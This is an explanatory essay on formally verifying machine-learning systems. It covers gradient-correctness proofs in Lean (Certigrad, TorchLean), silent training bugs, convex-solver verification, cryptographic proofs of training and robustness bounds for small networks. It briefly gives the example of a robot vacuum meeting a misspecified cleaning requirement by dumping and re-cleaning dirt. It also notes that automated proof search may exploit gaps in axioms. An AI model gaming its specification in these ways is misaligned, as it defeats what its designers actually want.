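# Formal verification of machine learning systems: proving the parts and specifying the whole

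## What can be verified in a system that learns

Formal verification means proving mathematically, under stated assumptions, that a program, model or machine satisfies a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what it must do. The method has a good record with conventional software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices). Its developers checked it against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

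Machine learning complicates verification because people write only part of the finished system. They write a program that adjusts many numbers, called parameters, until a model fits the data. The parameters determine what the model does. Existing methods can prove the program correct, but researchers disagree about how much such a proof establishes about the finished system and have found it hard to state formally what learning should achieve.

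A car with automatic emergency braking shows where the difficulty lies. A camera sends images to a detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs to tell obstacles from open road. When the detector reports an obstacle, a controller applies the brakes. If the car hits a pedestrian, the software that trained the detector may have contained a bug. Or that software was sound, but an engineer gave it mislabelled photographs or stopped it too early. Training may also have gone to plan and still produced a detector that misses people in dark coats. Finally, the detector may have reported the pedestrian correctly, but too late for a wet road. Each of these failures belongs to a different object that someone might try to verify:

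- the learning code, which is the software that carries out training, including the gradient computation, the optimiser and the handling of data;
- the training run, which is one execution of the learning code on particular data;
- the trained model, which is the fixed function that a training run produces;
- the whole system, which is the trained model together with the sensors, software, machinery and people it works with.

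### Specification, proof and validation

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from the usual form of a verification problem. It has three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier, itself a program, answers yes if S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, an execution of the system that violates Φ. In symbols the claim to prove is

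E, S ⊨ Φ

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies".

S and E are descriptions, and a proof applies to the actual car only as far as the descriptions match it. Even a neural network can differ from its description. In *TorchLean*, which presents a framework for writing and verifying neural networks, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out that one network may exist as a program, as an exported file and as compiled code for a graphics processor. Each conversion can alter details such as rounding or image padding, so engineers can prove a property of one version while the product runs another.

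The environment model raises a larger problem. Russell and colleagues give a verification theorem the form "If environment satisfies assumptions ϕ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ", and they describe two ways a verified system can still behave badly. The assumptions ϕ may be false in the real world, or the requirements ψ may be wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may be required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it can meet that requirement by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. A better requirement would specify how clean the floor should be. Checking that a specification is what people actually want is called validation, and no proof can replace it, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to test ψ against.

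Proofs about software are long, and people who check them by hand make mistakes. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. In Lean, a small kernel does this checking, so users need to trust only a little code. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) used a proof assistant both to write a learning system and to state the theorem that defines its correctness, so the proof fails if the program does not satisfy the theorem.

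### One step of learning

Suppose a toy detector has a single parameter w. It receives one number x, a measure of contrast in the middle of the image, and outputs the score w·x. A score of 1 means "obstacle" and 0 means "clear road". One training photograph has x = 2 and shows an obstacle, so the right score is y = 1. If w starts at 0.2, the detector outputs 0.4.

The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it measures error on the training data. Here it is the squared error, (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameter, 2(wx − y)x, which comes to 2 × (−0.6) × 2 = −2.4. Its negative sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the parameter against the gradient by a small multiple, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 the update is

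w ← 0.2 − 0.1 × (−2.4) = 0.44

The detector now outputs 0.88, and the loss has fallen to 0.0144. The routine that makes this change is the optimiser. A practical optimiser adjusts all the parameters at once, usually on a small batch of examples, and may also use stored information from earlier steps. George and colleagues write the general step as

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, Bₜ for the batch and sₜ for the optimiser's stored state.

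Correct code does not ensure a good result, even in the toy example. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same code moves w from 0.2 to 1.4, and the loss rises to 3.24. Each step multiplies the distance between w and its best value, 0.5, by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate, so w approaches 0.5 only if η is positive and below 0.25. Convergence means that the parameters or the loss approach a stated limit. It depends on the learning rate and the data as well as the code.

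Conversely, wrong code can give an acceptable result. Suppose the programmer forgets the factor 2 in the derivative. The gradient comes out as −1.2, w moves to 0.32 and the loss still falls, to about 0.13. Here the mistake only halves the effective learning rate. In a network whose loss has many terms, a missing factor in one of them would change the direction of the step, and a programmer who watched only the falling loss could easily overlook it.

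Learning usually ends before a system is put into use. Engineers freeze the parameters, and a proof about the trained model stays valid as long as nobody changes them. Online learning continues during use. If a braking system kept adjusting its detector on the road, the detector would compute a slightly different function after every drive, and a proof about one version would not cover the next. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either account for future changes in the learner or proceed step by step as the system changes.

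### Four sample specifications

**The learning code.** For every setting of the parameters and every batch of data, the gradient routine returns the true derivative of the loss:

∀θ, ∀B: grad(θ, B) = ∇L(θ; B)

George and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind in Lean. It covers any network built from the operations their framework supports, provided the derivative rule for each operation is correct. The environment in such a theorem is the computer that runs the code, so the problem resembles ordinary software verification. Nothing in the formula represents roads, pedestrians or any particular set of photographs, so the theorem would hold equally for a detector trained on random labels.

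**The training run.** Starting from the parameters θ₀, this run applied the optimiser n times to batches from the data set D and ended with a loss of at most 0.01:

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ) for every t < n, and L(θₙ; D) ≤ 0.01

The history of a training run is hard to establish afterwards. Software suppliers commonly publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, so that customers can detect tampering. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), the hash of a model file authenticates the file but not the process that produced it. An outsider also cannot repeat the training and compare hashes, because training is partly random and has no single correct output. The remaining option is to attest that a specific, auditable procedure took place under controlled conditions, but an attacker who controls the attesting machinery can forge the attestation.

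**The trained model.** For every photograph x in a set X of obstacle pictures, the detector f reports an obstacle in x and in every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel:

∀x ∈ X, ∀x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x′) = obstacle

This property, called robustness, depends only on f, not on how f was produced. It is much weaker than what the car's designers want, which is for the detector to report an obstacle exactly when there is one. To specify this formally, they would need to define "obstacle" in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues consider formal specifications for such components hard to write and perhaps impossible in some cases.

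Even robustness depends on the purpose of the model. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the example of a model that recognises cars, which should ignore a dented door on the road but not in a factory's quality control. She proposes to write the verification problem as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the trained model, P is the property, and D is the assumptions about data, which replace the environment. D has to cover unseen data, and Wing asks how anyone can trust a specification of such data.

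**The whole system.** If the road gives at least a stated grip and a stationary obstacle comes into view at least a stated distance ahead, the car never touches it:

E, S ⊨ ∀t: d(t) > 0

where d(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t. This formula contains no pixels, and the designers can write it without defining what an obstacle looks like. The cost is that everything now depends on E. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, needs half a second to react and can slow by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road. It covers 10 metres before the brakes bite and 25 metres while braking. A detector that reports the obstacle at 45 metres leaves 10 metres to spare. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 60 metres, and with the same detector and the same report it strikes the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. The arrangement is also a closed loop, in which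 the system's outputs change the world and so its own later inputs: once the car brakes, its camera receives different images.

### Early statements of the problem

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a 2015 paper to which many people at the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit organisation) contributed, already covered much of the present debate. It described verifying AI systems part by part as a promising approach. If designers built a system from distinct modules, guarantees about the individual components "can be combined according to their connections" into properties of the overall system. With a good theory of how to do this, even very large systems might have some safety guarantees. The survey also said that researchers lacked the formal algebra to define and compare such designs, and that engineering standards might in the end do more for large systems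 than formal proof.

The same survey separates two problems. One is to show that a learning agent will learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic conditions. The underlying problem, which the survey treats as a standard software problem, is to prove that a given program correctly implements the intended learning algorithm. Solving the software problem does not solve the learning problem. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), likewise concluded that existing techniques could verify the optimisation program, but that its correctness would not be enough without a way to specify how the system behaves as it learns.

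Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in artificial intelligence at Stanford, was less hopeful about specifications. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) records his view that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level "contracts", his word for requirements on a program, such as that an algorithm cannot read information outside its permitted bounds or that a number stays within a range. He said researchers lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated contracts with broad real-world application. Even simple contracts could fail in practice through side-channel attacks, which exploit something the formal description leaves out. Steinhardt expected this weakness to grow as systems interacted more with the physical world. He thought better tools would draw more researchers to the problem.

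Proof tools have improved a great deal since then. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), a theoretical paper on training whose central theorems come with machine-checked Lean proofs, reports that large language models have made it increasingly practical to formally verify research-level mathematics. Specification has not kept pace. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes a "specification bottleneck" for machines with learned components. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainties and the assumptions about the surroundings. Software can now generate candidate formulas from these instructions, but a well-formed formula may still omit an important exception. Easier proofs make Steinhardt's complaint more pressing, because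 a larger share of the remaining work is deciding what to prove.

Researchers hold four views on where to begin. Some would prove the learning code correct, since it is ordinary software and the methods exist. Others verify the trained model and leave its training aside, because the model is what runs. A third group wants to specify the whole system before anyone specifies its parts. The last group tries to prove properties of the training process, such as convergence and generalisation (how well a trained model performs on data outside its training set). The four groups disagree about whether guarantees about components combine into a guarantee about the whole, whether correct optimisation determines what a model learns, and whether anyone can specify in advance a system that keeps learning.

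## The case for proving the learning code correct

The argument for starting with the learning code is that its errors are hard to diagnose. When training goes badly, the data may be noisy, the model may suit the problem poorly, the learning rate may be too high, or rounding errors may have built up. A coding error in the gradient routine can produce the same symptoms. Selsam and colleagues observe that developers often blame one of the other causes because they are so common, and the coding error can then persist indefinitely. A proof that the code computes what its designers intended rules out that cause for every model and data set the theorem covers, so engineers investigating a failure can look elsewhere. This is useful even if the correct code produces a poor model.

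### How coding errors stay hidden

Selsam and colleagues give an example from Theano, a machine-learning library that was then almost ten years old. A user reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers ran experiments and compared Theano with other systems before agreeing that the most likely cause was an error in the library. When the Selsam paper came out in 2017, nobody had found the error or worked out which other models it affected.

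Programmers call this kind of error a silent bug because the program gives wrong results without crashing or raising a warning. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories and explains that no single test can catch them all because the correct output depends on the operation, its input and the context of the call. Testers therefore have to devise a separate check for each use.

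Training a large model on many processors at once creates more places for silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares the intermediate values of a distributed training run with those of a trusted version running on one device. Small differences are normal, because splitting a calculation changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The paper derives thresholds above which rounding no longer explains the difference. Using these thresholds, the tool detected 14 silent bugs, three of them new, in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for distributed training.

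*TTrace* also cites two bug reports from 2025 about TransformerEngine, an NVIDIA library for training language models. According to one report, the weight gradients from version 2.1 did not match those from version 1.12. Unless the mismatch was only rounding error, at least one version was computing wrong gradients. The other report describes wrong gradients in the attention layers, which relate the parts of a text to one another. These errors appeared when a user switched on a setting that divides long inputs among several devices.

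These reports show that gradient errors occur in software that people use to train large models, but a count of bugs does not measure how many models they have spoiled. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such bugs concentrated on users' own programs and on libraries, and paid little attention to the compilers that turn a model into fast code for a particular chip.

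The comparison in *TTrace* cannot detect a wrong formula that the single-device and distributed versions share, because the two versions will agree. To find such an error, someone has to compare the code with the mathematics.

### What static analysis finds

Engineers can already find some errors without a mathematical specification by using static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe applying a commercial analyser, Polyspace Bug Finder, to the C and C++ code of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that recognises objects in images. The analysed code included the routines that train the network.

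The analyser found files that the program never closed and memory that it never released. It also found possible divisions by zero in the training code, including the part that computes the loss, and many unchecked calls to `free()`, the C function that releases memory. Khlaaf and Ryan warn that these calls could make the program load incorrect but plausible weights. In the braking car, a detector with this fault would still report obstacles, but less reliably, and its engineers would probably suspect the photographs or the training. Another fault was in a demonstration program that displays live video while the network processes it. The two tasks could conflict over the same stored image, so the network might process a corrupted picture and miss an object.

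Later YOLO code had problems too. In *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits reports five high-severity and three medium-severity findings in YOLOv7, whose code had no unit tests. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) use the earlier YOLO analysis to argue that formal methods can already strengthen the ordinary software used to build models. (Khlaaf contributed to both works.) Brundage and colleagues add that much learning code is in Python, for which analysis tools are far weaker than for C. A Python variable can hold a number and later hold text, so an analyser can infer much less from the code alone.

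Static analysis can find a division by zero, which is an error in almost any program, but it cannot detect a wrong sign in a formula, because the code is still valid and simply computes something else. Khlaaf and Ryan therefore leave open whether mathematical bugs in the training routines had affected the network.

### How a failed proof exposes a wrong gradient

Selsam and colleagues show with a small example what a proof assistant adds. The softplus function, which some neural networks use, is

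softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

Suppose a programmer writes the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) as 1/(1 + eˣ) instead of eˣ/(1 + eˣ). At x = π, where eˣ is about 23.14, the wrong formula gives about 0.041 and the correct one about 0.959.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Both formulas give exactly 0.5 at x = 0, so a test at that point would pass. Both are positive everywhere, so the loss could still fall, as it did when the toy detector's gradient lacked its factor of 2. But at x = π, the steps would be about 23 times too small.

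In Lean, the programmer first writes the specification: for every real number x, the program's output equals the derivative of softplus at x. The programmer then tries to prove that the program meets it. One command replaces the names of the functions with their definitions. Another applies the known derivative rules for logarithms, exponentials and sums. Lean then displays what remains to be proved:

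1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This equation has no proof, because its two sides differ for every x except 0. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written. Once the programmer corrects the code, the same sequence of commands completes the proof, and the corrected function returns 0.958576 at π.

The proof covers every real number, not just the points someone thought to test. When the code is wrong, the failed proof also leads the programmer to the faulty expression. But a proof can also fail when the code is correct, because the programmer chose the wrong proof steps or the specification lacks a necessary condition.

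### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues used the same method to build Certigrad, a complete system for training a broad class of models. A user describes a model as a stochastic computation graph, a network of operations in which some nodes draw random numbers. The graph's final output therefore varies between runs, and the loss is its expected value, the average over all possible draws.

Computing the gradient of that average exactly is usually impractical. Certigrad draws one set of random values and computes a gradient from them by backpropagation, which works backwards through the graph from the cost to the parameters. The main theorem is that these sampled gradients are right on average:

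E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the graph, θ the parameters, X the values at the nodes in one run, and E the expected value. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. A single sampled gradient may be far off, but the errors average out over many samples.

Coding errors are even harder to see in programs that use randomness. Selsam and colleagues describe a programmer who works out by hand a formula for an average involving two normal distributions and writes σ² − μ² instead of σ² + μ². The program still runs, and its results are merely disappointing. To find the mistake, the programmer has to suspect this formula, write a slow simulation of the same quantity and check whether the two differ systematically. Trying to prove the formula correct would have exposed the wrong sign before the first experiment.

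#### What the theorem assumes about the model

The equation for the gradients holds only under certain conditions, some of which the developers discovered while attempting the proof. The graph must be well formed, which means, for example, that each node has its own identifier and each final cost is a single number. Certain operations must have derivatives whatever the random draws are. The integrals that define the averages must exist, and moving the derivative inside them must be valid.

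Most models used in practice meet these conditions, but the general theorem does not prove that any particular model does. Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tries to prove the conditions for a given model, and they used it on the model they later trained.

They let the proof guide how they wrote the code. They began with a placeholder that always returned zero, and extended it whenever Lean displayed a goal that the code could not meet. Once this simple version was correct, they wrote a faster one that stored intermediate results, and proved the two equivalent. The code for storing results was short, but they made two mistakes in it, one conceptual and one syntactic, which they found and corrected while attempting the proof.

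#### What the proof takes on trust

Certigrad's developers did not construct the real numbers or integration from first principles. They assumed the standard properties as axioms, including the derivative rules for the exponential and the logarithm. This saves work but requires care, because a single false axiom can make every theorem worthless. They give the example of the rule x/x = 1 without the condition that x is not zero, from which it follows that

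0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

Once a user can prove that 0 equals 1, they can prove anything, including that a wrong program is correct. In their first draft, the developers knowingly left some conditions about integrals out of the axioms. When they repaired the axioms, they had to add conditions to the theorem, but the program did not change.

The proof also does not cover the matrix operations, which are the most demanding part of the computation. For speed, Certigrad passes them to Eigen, an existing C++ library that nobody had verified for this purpose. If an Eigen routine differs from the operation defined in Lean, the theorem does not describe the running program. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while the computer rounds.

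Finally, the main theorem covers the gradients but not how the optimiser uses them. The gradients could be unbiased even if the rule that updates the parameters were wrong. Someone could also specify that rule and prove it correct, and a full proof of the learning code would have to do so.

#### The comparison with TensorFlow

To test whether Certigrad was practical, Selsam and colleagues used it to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They also trained the same model with the same optimiser in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and ran both systems on two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer per epoch (one pass through the data).

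The proof adds no running time, because Lean checks it once, during development. Training spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which Eigen does quickly. This is why Certigrad could nearly match TensorFlow's speed, but it also means that unverified code did most of the computation. The experiment was also small and used neither graphics processors nor distributed training.

The proof took far more labour than computing time. The developers report that it increased their workload substantially, although they found the work less mentally demanding because Lean kept track of how the parts fitted together. They concluded in hindsight that they had removed all the bugs well before finishing the proof, and recommend partial use of the method to developers who do not need complete assurance.

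### TorchLean

Certigrad's developers had to write their own mathematical libraries. By 2026 Lean users shared a large one, mathlib, and George and colleagues could draw on it when they built TorchLean. Its users define and train networks in a style close to that of PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. TorchLean converts a supported network into a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical definition in Lean, and the central theorem about gradients applies to that graph:

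backprop(G, x, ȳ) = (DG(x))ᵀ ȳ

DG(x) is the table of derivatives of each of the graph's outputs with respect to each of its inputs, and the raised T swaps the table's rows and columns. The numbers in ȳ weight the outputs. When the loss is the only output, ȳ is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient.

The proof starts from the derivative rule for each operation and combines the rules along the graph. A typical difficulty arises when two later operations use the same value. For example, if the loss is v² + 3v and v = 2, the first term contributes 2v = 4 to the derivative and the second contributes 3, so the gradient is 7. A program that overwrote one contribution with the other instead of adding them would return 3 or 4. The theorem rules out this mistake in every graph that meets its conditions, however large.

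ReLU, a common function that returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no derivative at 0. George and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with extra conditions for such points, where the program follows a fixed convention. Integer data such as labels pass through a separate channel because differentiating with respect to a label makes no sense.

TorchLean also prevents some errors before anyone attempts a proof. Each array's dimensions are part of its type, so Lean rejects programs that combine arrays with incompatible dimensions. In ordinary libraries, a programmer can add a list of numbers along the wrong axis of a table and still get a table of plausible size.

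#### The trusted parts of TorchLean

The gradient theorem is about exact real numbers. TorchLean includes a separate bit-by-bit model of 32-bit computer arithmetic, but we still have to assume that a particular chip behaves like the model.

TorchLean can call kernels, which are small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, on NVIDIA's graphics processors. George and colleagues did not prove these kernels correct, but they pair each one with the formal definition of the operation it should perform. Where they have only tested that the two agree, they record the agreement as an assumption. For example, a theorem relates FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, to the ordinary definition of attention, but the proof does not cover the kernel that runs FlashAttention on the processor.

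Users can avoid the kernels by running everything in Lean's own model of arithmetic, but this is extremely slow. When George and colleagues refined a neural network that controls a machine, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-by-bit arithmetic, some 80,000 times as long. The delay comes from simulating the arithmetic, not from the gradient theorem. Anyone who needs speed has to run the arithmetic on the hardware and accept the assumptions about it.

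Current proofs would not have prevented the faults in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, which weakens the practical case for proving the learning code correct. Those faults occurred in distributed software and in a GPU library, and TorchLean assumes that its own GPU code is correct. A formal definition of each operation could still have helped testers find the faults, because it is a better reference for checking a kernel than another program is. George and colleagues name coverage and the agreement between kernels and definitions as main limitations. Each new operation needs a definition, a derivative rule and a model of its rounding before the theorems can cover it.

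### How AI changes the cost of proofs

Much of this remaining work is the kind that made Certigrad laborious, and AI systems can now do some of it. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents help to design optimisation methods, propose proofs about them and translate the proofs into Lean. The researchers used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through a 200-dollar-a-month subscription, and did most of the other computation on a laptop. They obtained convergence proofs for two methods, one of them new, and Lean checked the main theorems.

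The full cost is higher than the subscription price, because three specialists designed the workflow and a person approves or revises the result of every stage. The theorems also concern methods written as short formulas and applied to convex functions, a well-behaved class that does not generally include the loss of a neural network. None of the proofs involved connecting a formula to thousands of lines of code for a graphics processor. The work is good evidence that proofs about optimisation have become cheaper, but only indirect evidence that proofs about industrial learning code will too.

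Automation makes proofs easier to produce, but people still have to check the axioms and definitions, and the checks on the axioms may need to be stricter. Selsam and colleagues were comfortable using incomplete axioms in a first draft because a well-meaning developer is very unlikely to exploit a gap in them by accident. There is less reason for this confidence when an automated search looks for any proof that Lean will accept, since the shortest proof may use the gap.

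### Optimisers with a complete specification

Correct gradients do not ensure that an optimiser reaches a good solution. Engineers can prove that some optimisation programs in control software do reach one, and a comparison with these programs shows what the specification of learning code lacks. In model predictive control, a computer predicts how a vehicle will move over the next few moments, solves an optimisation problem to choose the best control inputs, applies the first of them and then repeats the process. Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020), in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, note that driverless cars and reusable rockets already use optimisation in this way, but that the software is not qualified to the level required for civil aircraft.

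They verified a C program that solves such problems. Within a number of iterations fixed in advance, it must return a point x̂ that satisfies

x̂ ∈ X and f(x̂) ≤ f(x\*) + ε

X is the set of feasible points, which satisfy all the constraints, such as the limits on an engine's thrust. f is the function to be minimized, x\* is the best feasible point, and ε is the error the engineers will tolerate. The specification is complete in the sense that it includes everything the controller needs from the solver, namely a feasible answer that is close enough to the best one and arrives on time.

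Such a proof is possible because the problems are convex. The graph of a convex function never lies below any of its tangents, so wherever the function slopes upwards, it cannot reach a lower value further along in that direction. Every local minimum is therefore also a global one, and the gradient at a single point rules out half of the space as a location for the minimum.

The verified program uses the ellipsoid method, which repeats this halving. It starts with a ball that contains every feasible point. At the centre it computes the gradient of the cost, or of a constraint that the centre violates, and discards the half that cannot contain the best point. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it and continues from the new centre. In n dimensions, every step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(n+1))).

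The number of steps follows from this rate. Let R be the radius of a ball that contains the feasible set, r the radius of a ball that fits inside it, and V a bound on how much the cost varies over it. If the feasible set shrinks towards x\* by the factor ε/V, convexity ensures that every point of the shrunken copy has a cost within ε of the best. The copy still contains a ball of radius rε/V. When the ellipsoid has become smaller than the copy, the method must have discarded at least one of the copy's points. It discards only points that are no better than the best one it has found, so that one must also lie within ε of the optimum. The volume has to fall by a factor of at most (RV/rε)ⁿ before this happens, which takes

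N = 2n(n + 1) log(RV/rε)

steps. With 10 variables, R a hundred times r and V a thousand times ε, the program needs about 2,533 steps. Engineers can work this out before the vehicle moves and check that the computer has enough time.

To connect the theorem with the C code, Cohen and colleagues annotated each function with the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The Frama-C analyser turned the annotations into logical formulas, which an automatic prover proved. Because the controller solves a new problem at every moment, they also assumed a limit on the vehicle's state and computed values of R and r that hold for every state within that limit. The guarantee does not cover states outside it. They chose the ellipsoid method because its proof is simple, although interior-point methods are usually faster. *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2018) had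 earlier given the first code-level proof of an interior-point program, but it covered only linear problems and assumed some mathematical lemmas without proving them.

### Why neural-network training has no such specification

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and the halving argument then fails even with one parameter. Take the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w

which is 0.3 at w = 1 and −0.3 at w = −1. At w = 0.5 the gradient is −1.2. If the function were convex, a solver could discard every value below 0.5. Here it would discard the better of the two valleys. Gradient descent with small steps moves to the right and settles near w = 0.96, where the gradient is zero and the loss is about 0.29. Nothing in the value or the slope at that point reveals that a loss of about −0.31 exists elsewhere.

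An engineer who inspects a finished training run is in the same position. The engineer can read the final loss, but without convexity the gradient doesn't bound how far it is above the lowest possible loss, so training has no counterpart to the second half of the solver's specification. The first half adds little, because ordinary training allows any parameter values, so every point is feasible. Size would be an obstacle even if the loss were convex. The number of ellipsoid steps grows with the square of the number of variables, and for a billion parameters the factor 2n(n + 1) alone is about 2 × 10¹⁸. Existing convergence theorems for non-convex training generally guarantee something weaker than a loss close to the lowest possible.

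A complete proof of the learning code would show that the gradients are right, that the optimiser applies its update rule correctly and that the program handles the data as specified. The resulting parameters could still be poor, even as measured by the training loss.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A proof about the learning code also does not show a buyer that the supplier ran that code. Cryptographers have developed proofs of training for this purpose. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data and the model without revealing them. The supplier then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement about the hidden data and model is true without disclosing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the statement is that the released model results from running a declared algorithm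 on the committed data.

Such a certificate covers the training run and does not replace a proof of the code. If the declared algorithm contains the wrong softplus derivative, the supplier can still prove that the run followed it. With both proofs, a buyer would know that the code computes the right gradients and that this code produced the model.

Cryptographic proofs still take too much computation for large training runs. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of 882 seconds for each training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters, using a system called Kaizen. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), another system, zkDL, can prove the forward and backward computations for a network of similar size in tens of seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces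 the work by training only a small set of parameters added to a language model, and reports about 17 to 31 seconds for each step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) replaces zero-knowledge proofs with a third party that repeats the training, under controls on the hardware differences that normally make two runs diverge. This takes far less computation, but the supplier has to trust the third party with its data.

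Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving nothing about how the model was trained. The supplier commits to a finished language model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the supplier proves what loss the model attains on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds. These times are estimates for a full audit, calculated by adding separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs. The researchers warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use. It also gives no assurance about the learning code, because a program with a faulty gradient routine would pass if its model happened to do well on the auditor's sequences.

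## The case for verifying the trained model and leaving its training aside

The certificate that Liang and colleagues propose covers only the released language model, regardless of how its supplier trained it. Many researchers in formal verification take the same approach to proofs. They argue that a trained model is a fixed function made of additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear operations, so anyone who has the file can try to prove that it satisfies a specification. A faulty gradient routine or mislabelled photographs matter only if they produce a model that violates the specification, in which case no sound proof is possible. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) found that the large majority of such methods verify trained neural networks.

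Engineers have a similar choice with compilers, which translate source code into the binary code that a processor runs. They can use a verified compiler such as CompCert, whose developers proved in Rocq that its output is equivalent to the C program it translates. Or they can analyse the binary code directly, in which case it doesn't matter which compiler produced it. Urban and Miné describe how makers of aircraft software compile with CompCert and also run analysers on the binary code to find limits on its running time and memory use.

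For neural networks, the comparison with compilers favours checking the trained model over verifying the code that trains it. A compiler has a complete specification, because the binary code must do what the source code does. A trained model has no source code to match, so it may still be bad even if the training code is perfect. However, engineers have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the model.

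### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which applies the earlier robustness specification to one input at a time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network δ-locally robust at an input if its label stays the same whenever each input number changes by at most δ. Unlike the earlier specification, their definition does not require the label to be correct. A detector that reports "clear road" for an image of a pedestrian and for every image within δ of it is locally robust at that image, so engineers usually start from an input the network classifies correctly.

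Suppose a small detector receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which measure the contrast in the left and right halves of an image. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The detector reports an obstacle when y is above 0.5. For a photograph with x₁ = x₂ = 0.7, the neurons give 1.4 and 0.4, so y = 1 and the detector correctly reports an obstacle. We want to know whether it is locally robust at this photograph for δ = 0.3, meaning each input can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.

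Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many such inputs. Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 2]

h₁ lies in [0.8, 2]

h₂ lies in [0, 1]

y lies in [0.8 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−0.2, 2]

The last range extends below 0.5, so the method fails to prove robustness. But no permitted input makes y equal to −0.2. That would require h₁ at its smallest, where x₁ + x₂ = 0.8, and h₂ at its largest, where x₁ + x₂ = 2. The intervals give each neuron's range but don't capture that both neurons depend on the same sum.

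Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0, and y = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, the second neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1, and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1

Every permitted input belongs to at least one of these cases, so y never falls below 0.8 and the detector is robust. The first neuron needs no split because its input is always positive. The sums cancel because the network is linear within each case. Plain intervals would still give the range [0, 2] in the second case.

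Another remedy is to bound each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. As the input of the second neuron goes from −0.2 to 1, its output never rises above the line that joins the two end points, so h₂ ≤ (5/6)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8). Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂)/6 + 2/3 ≥ 0.8

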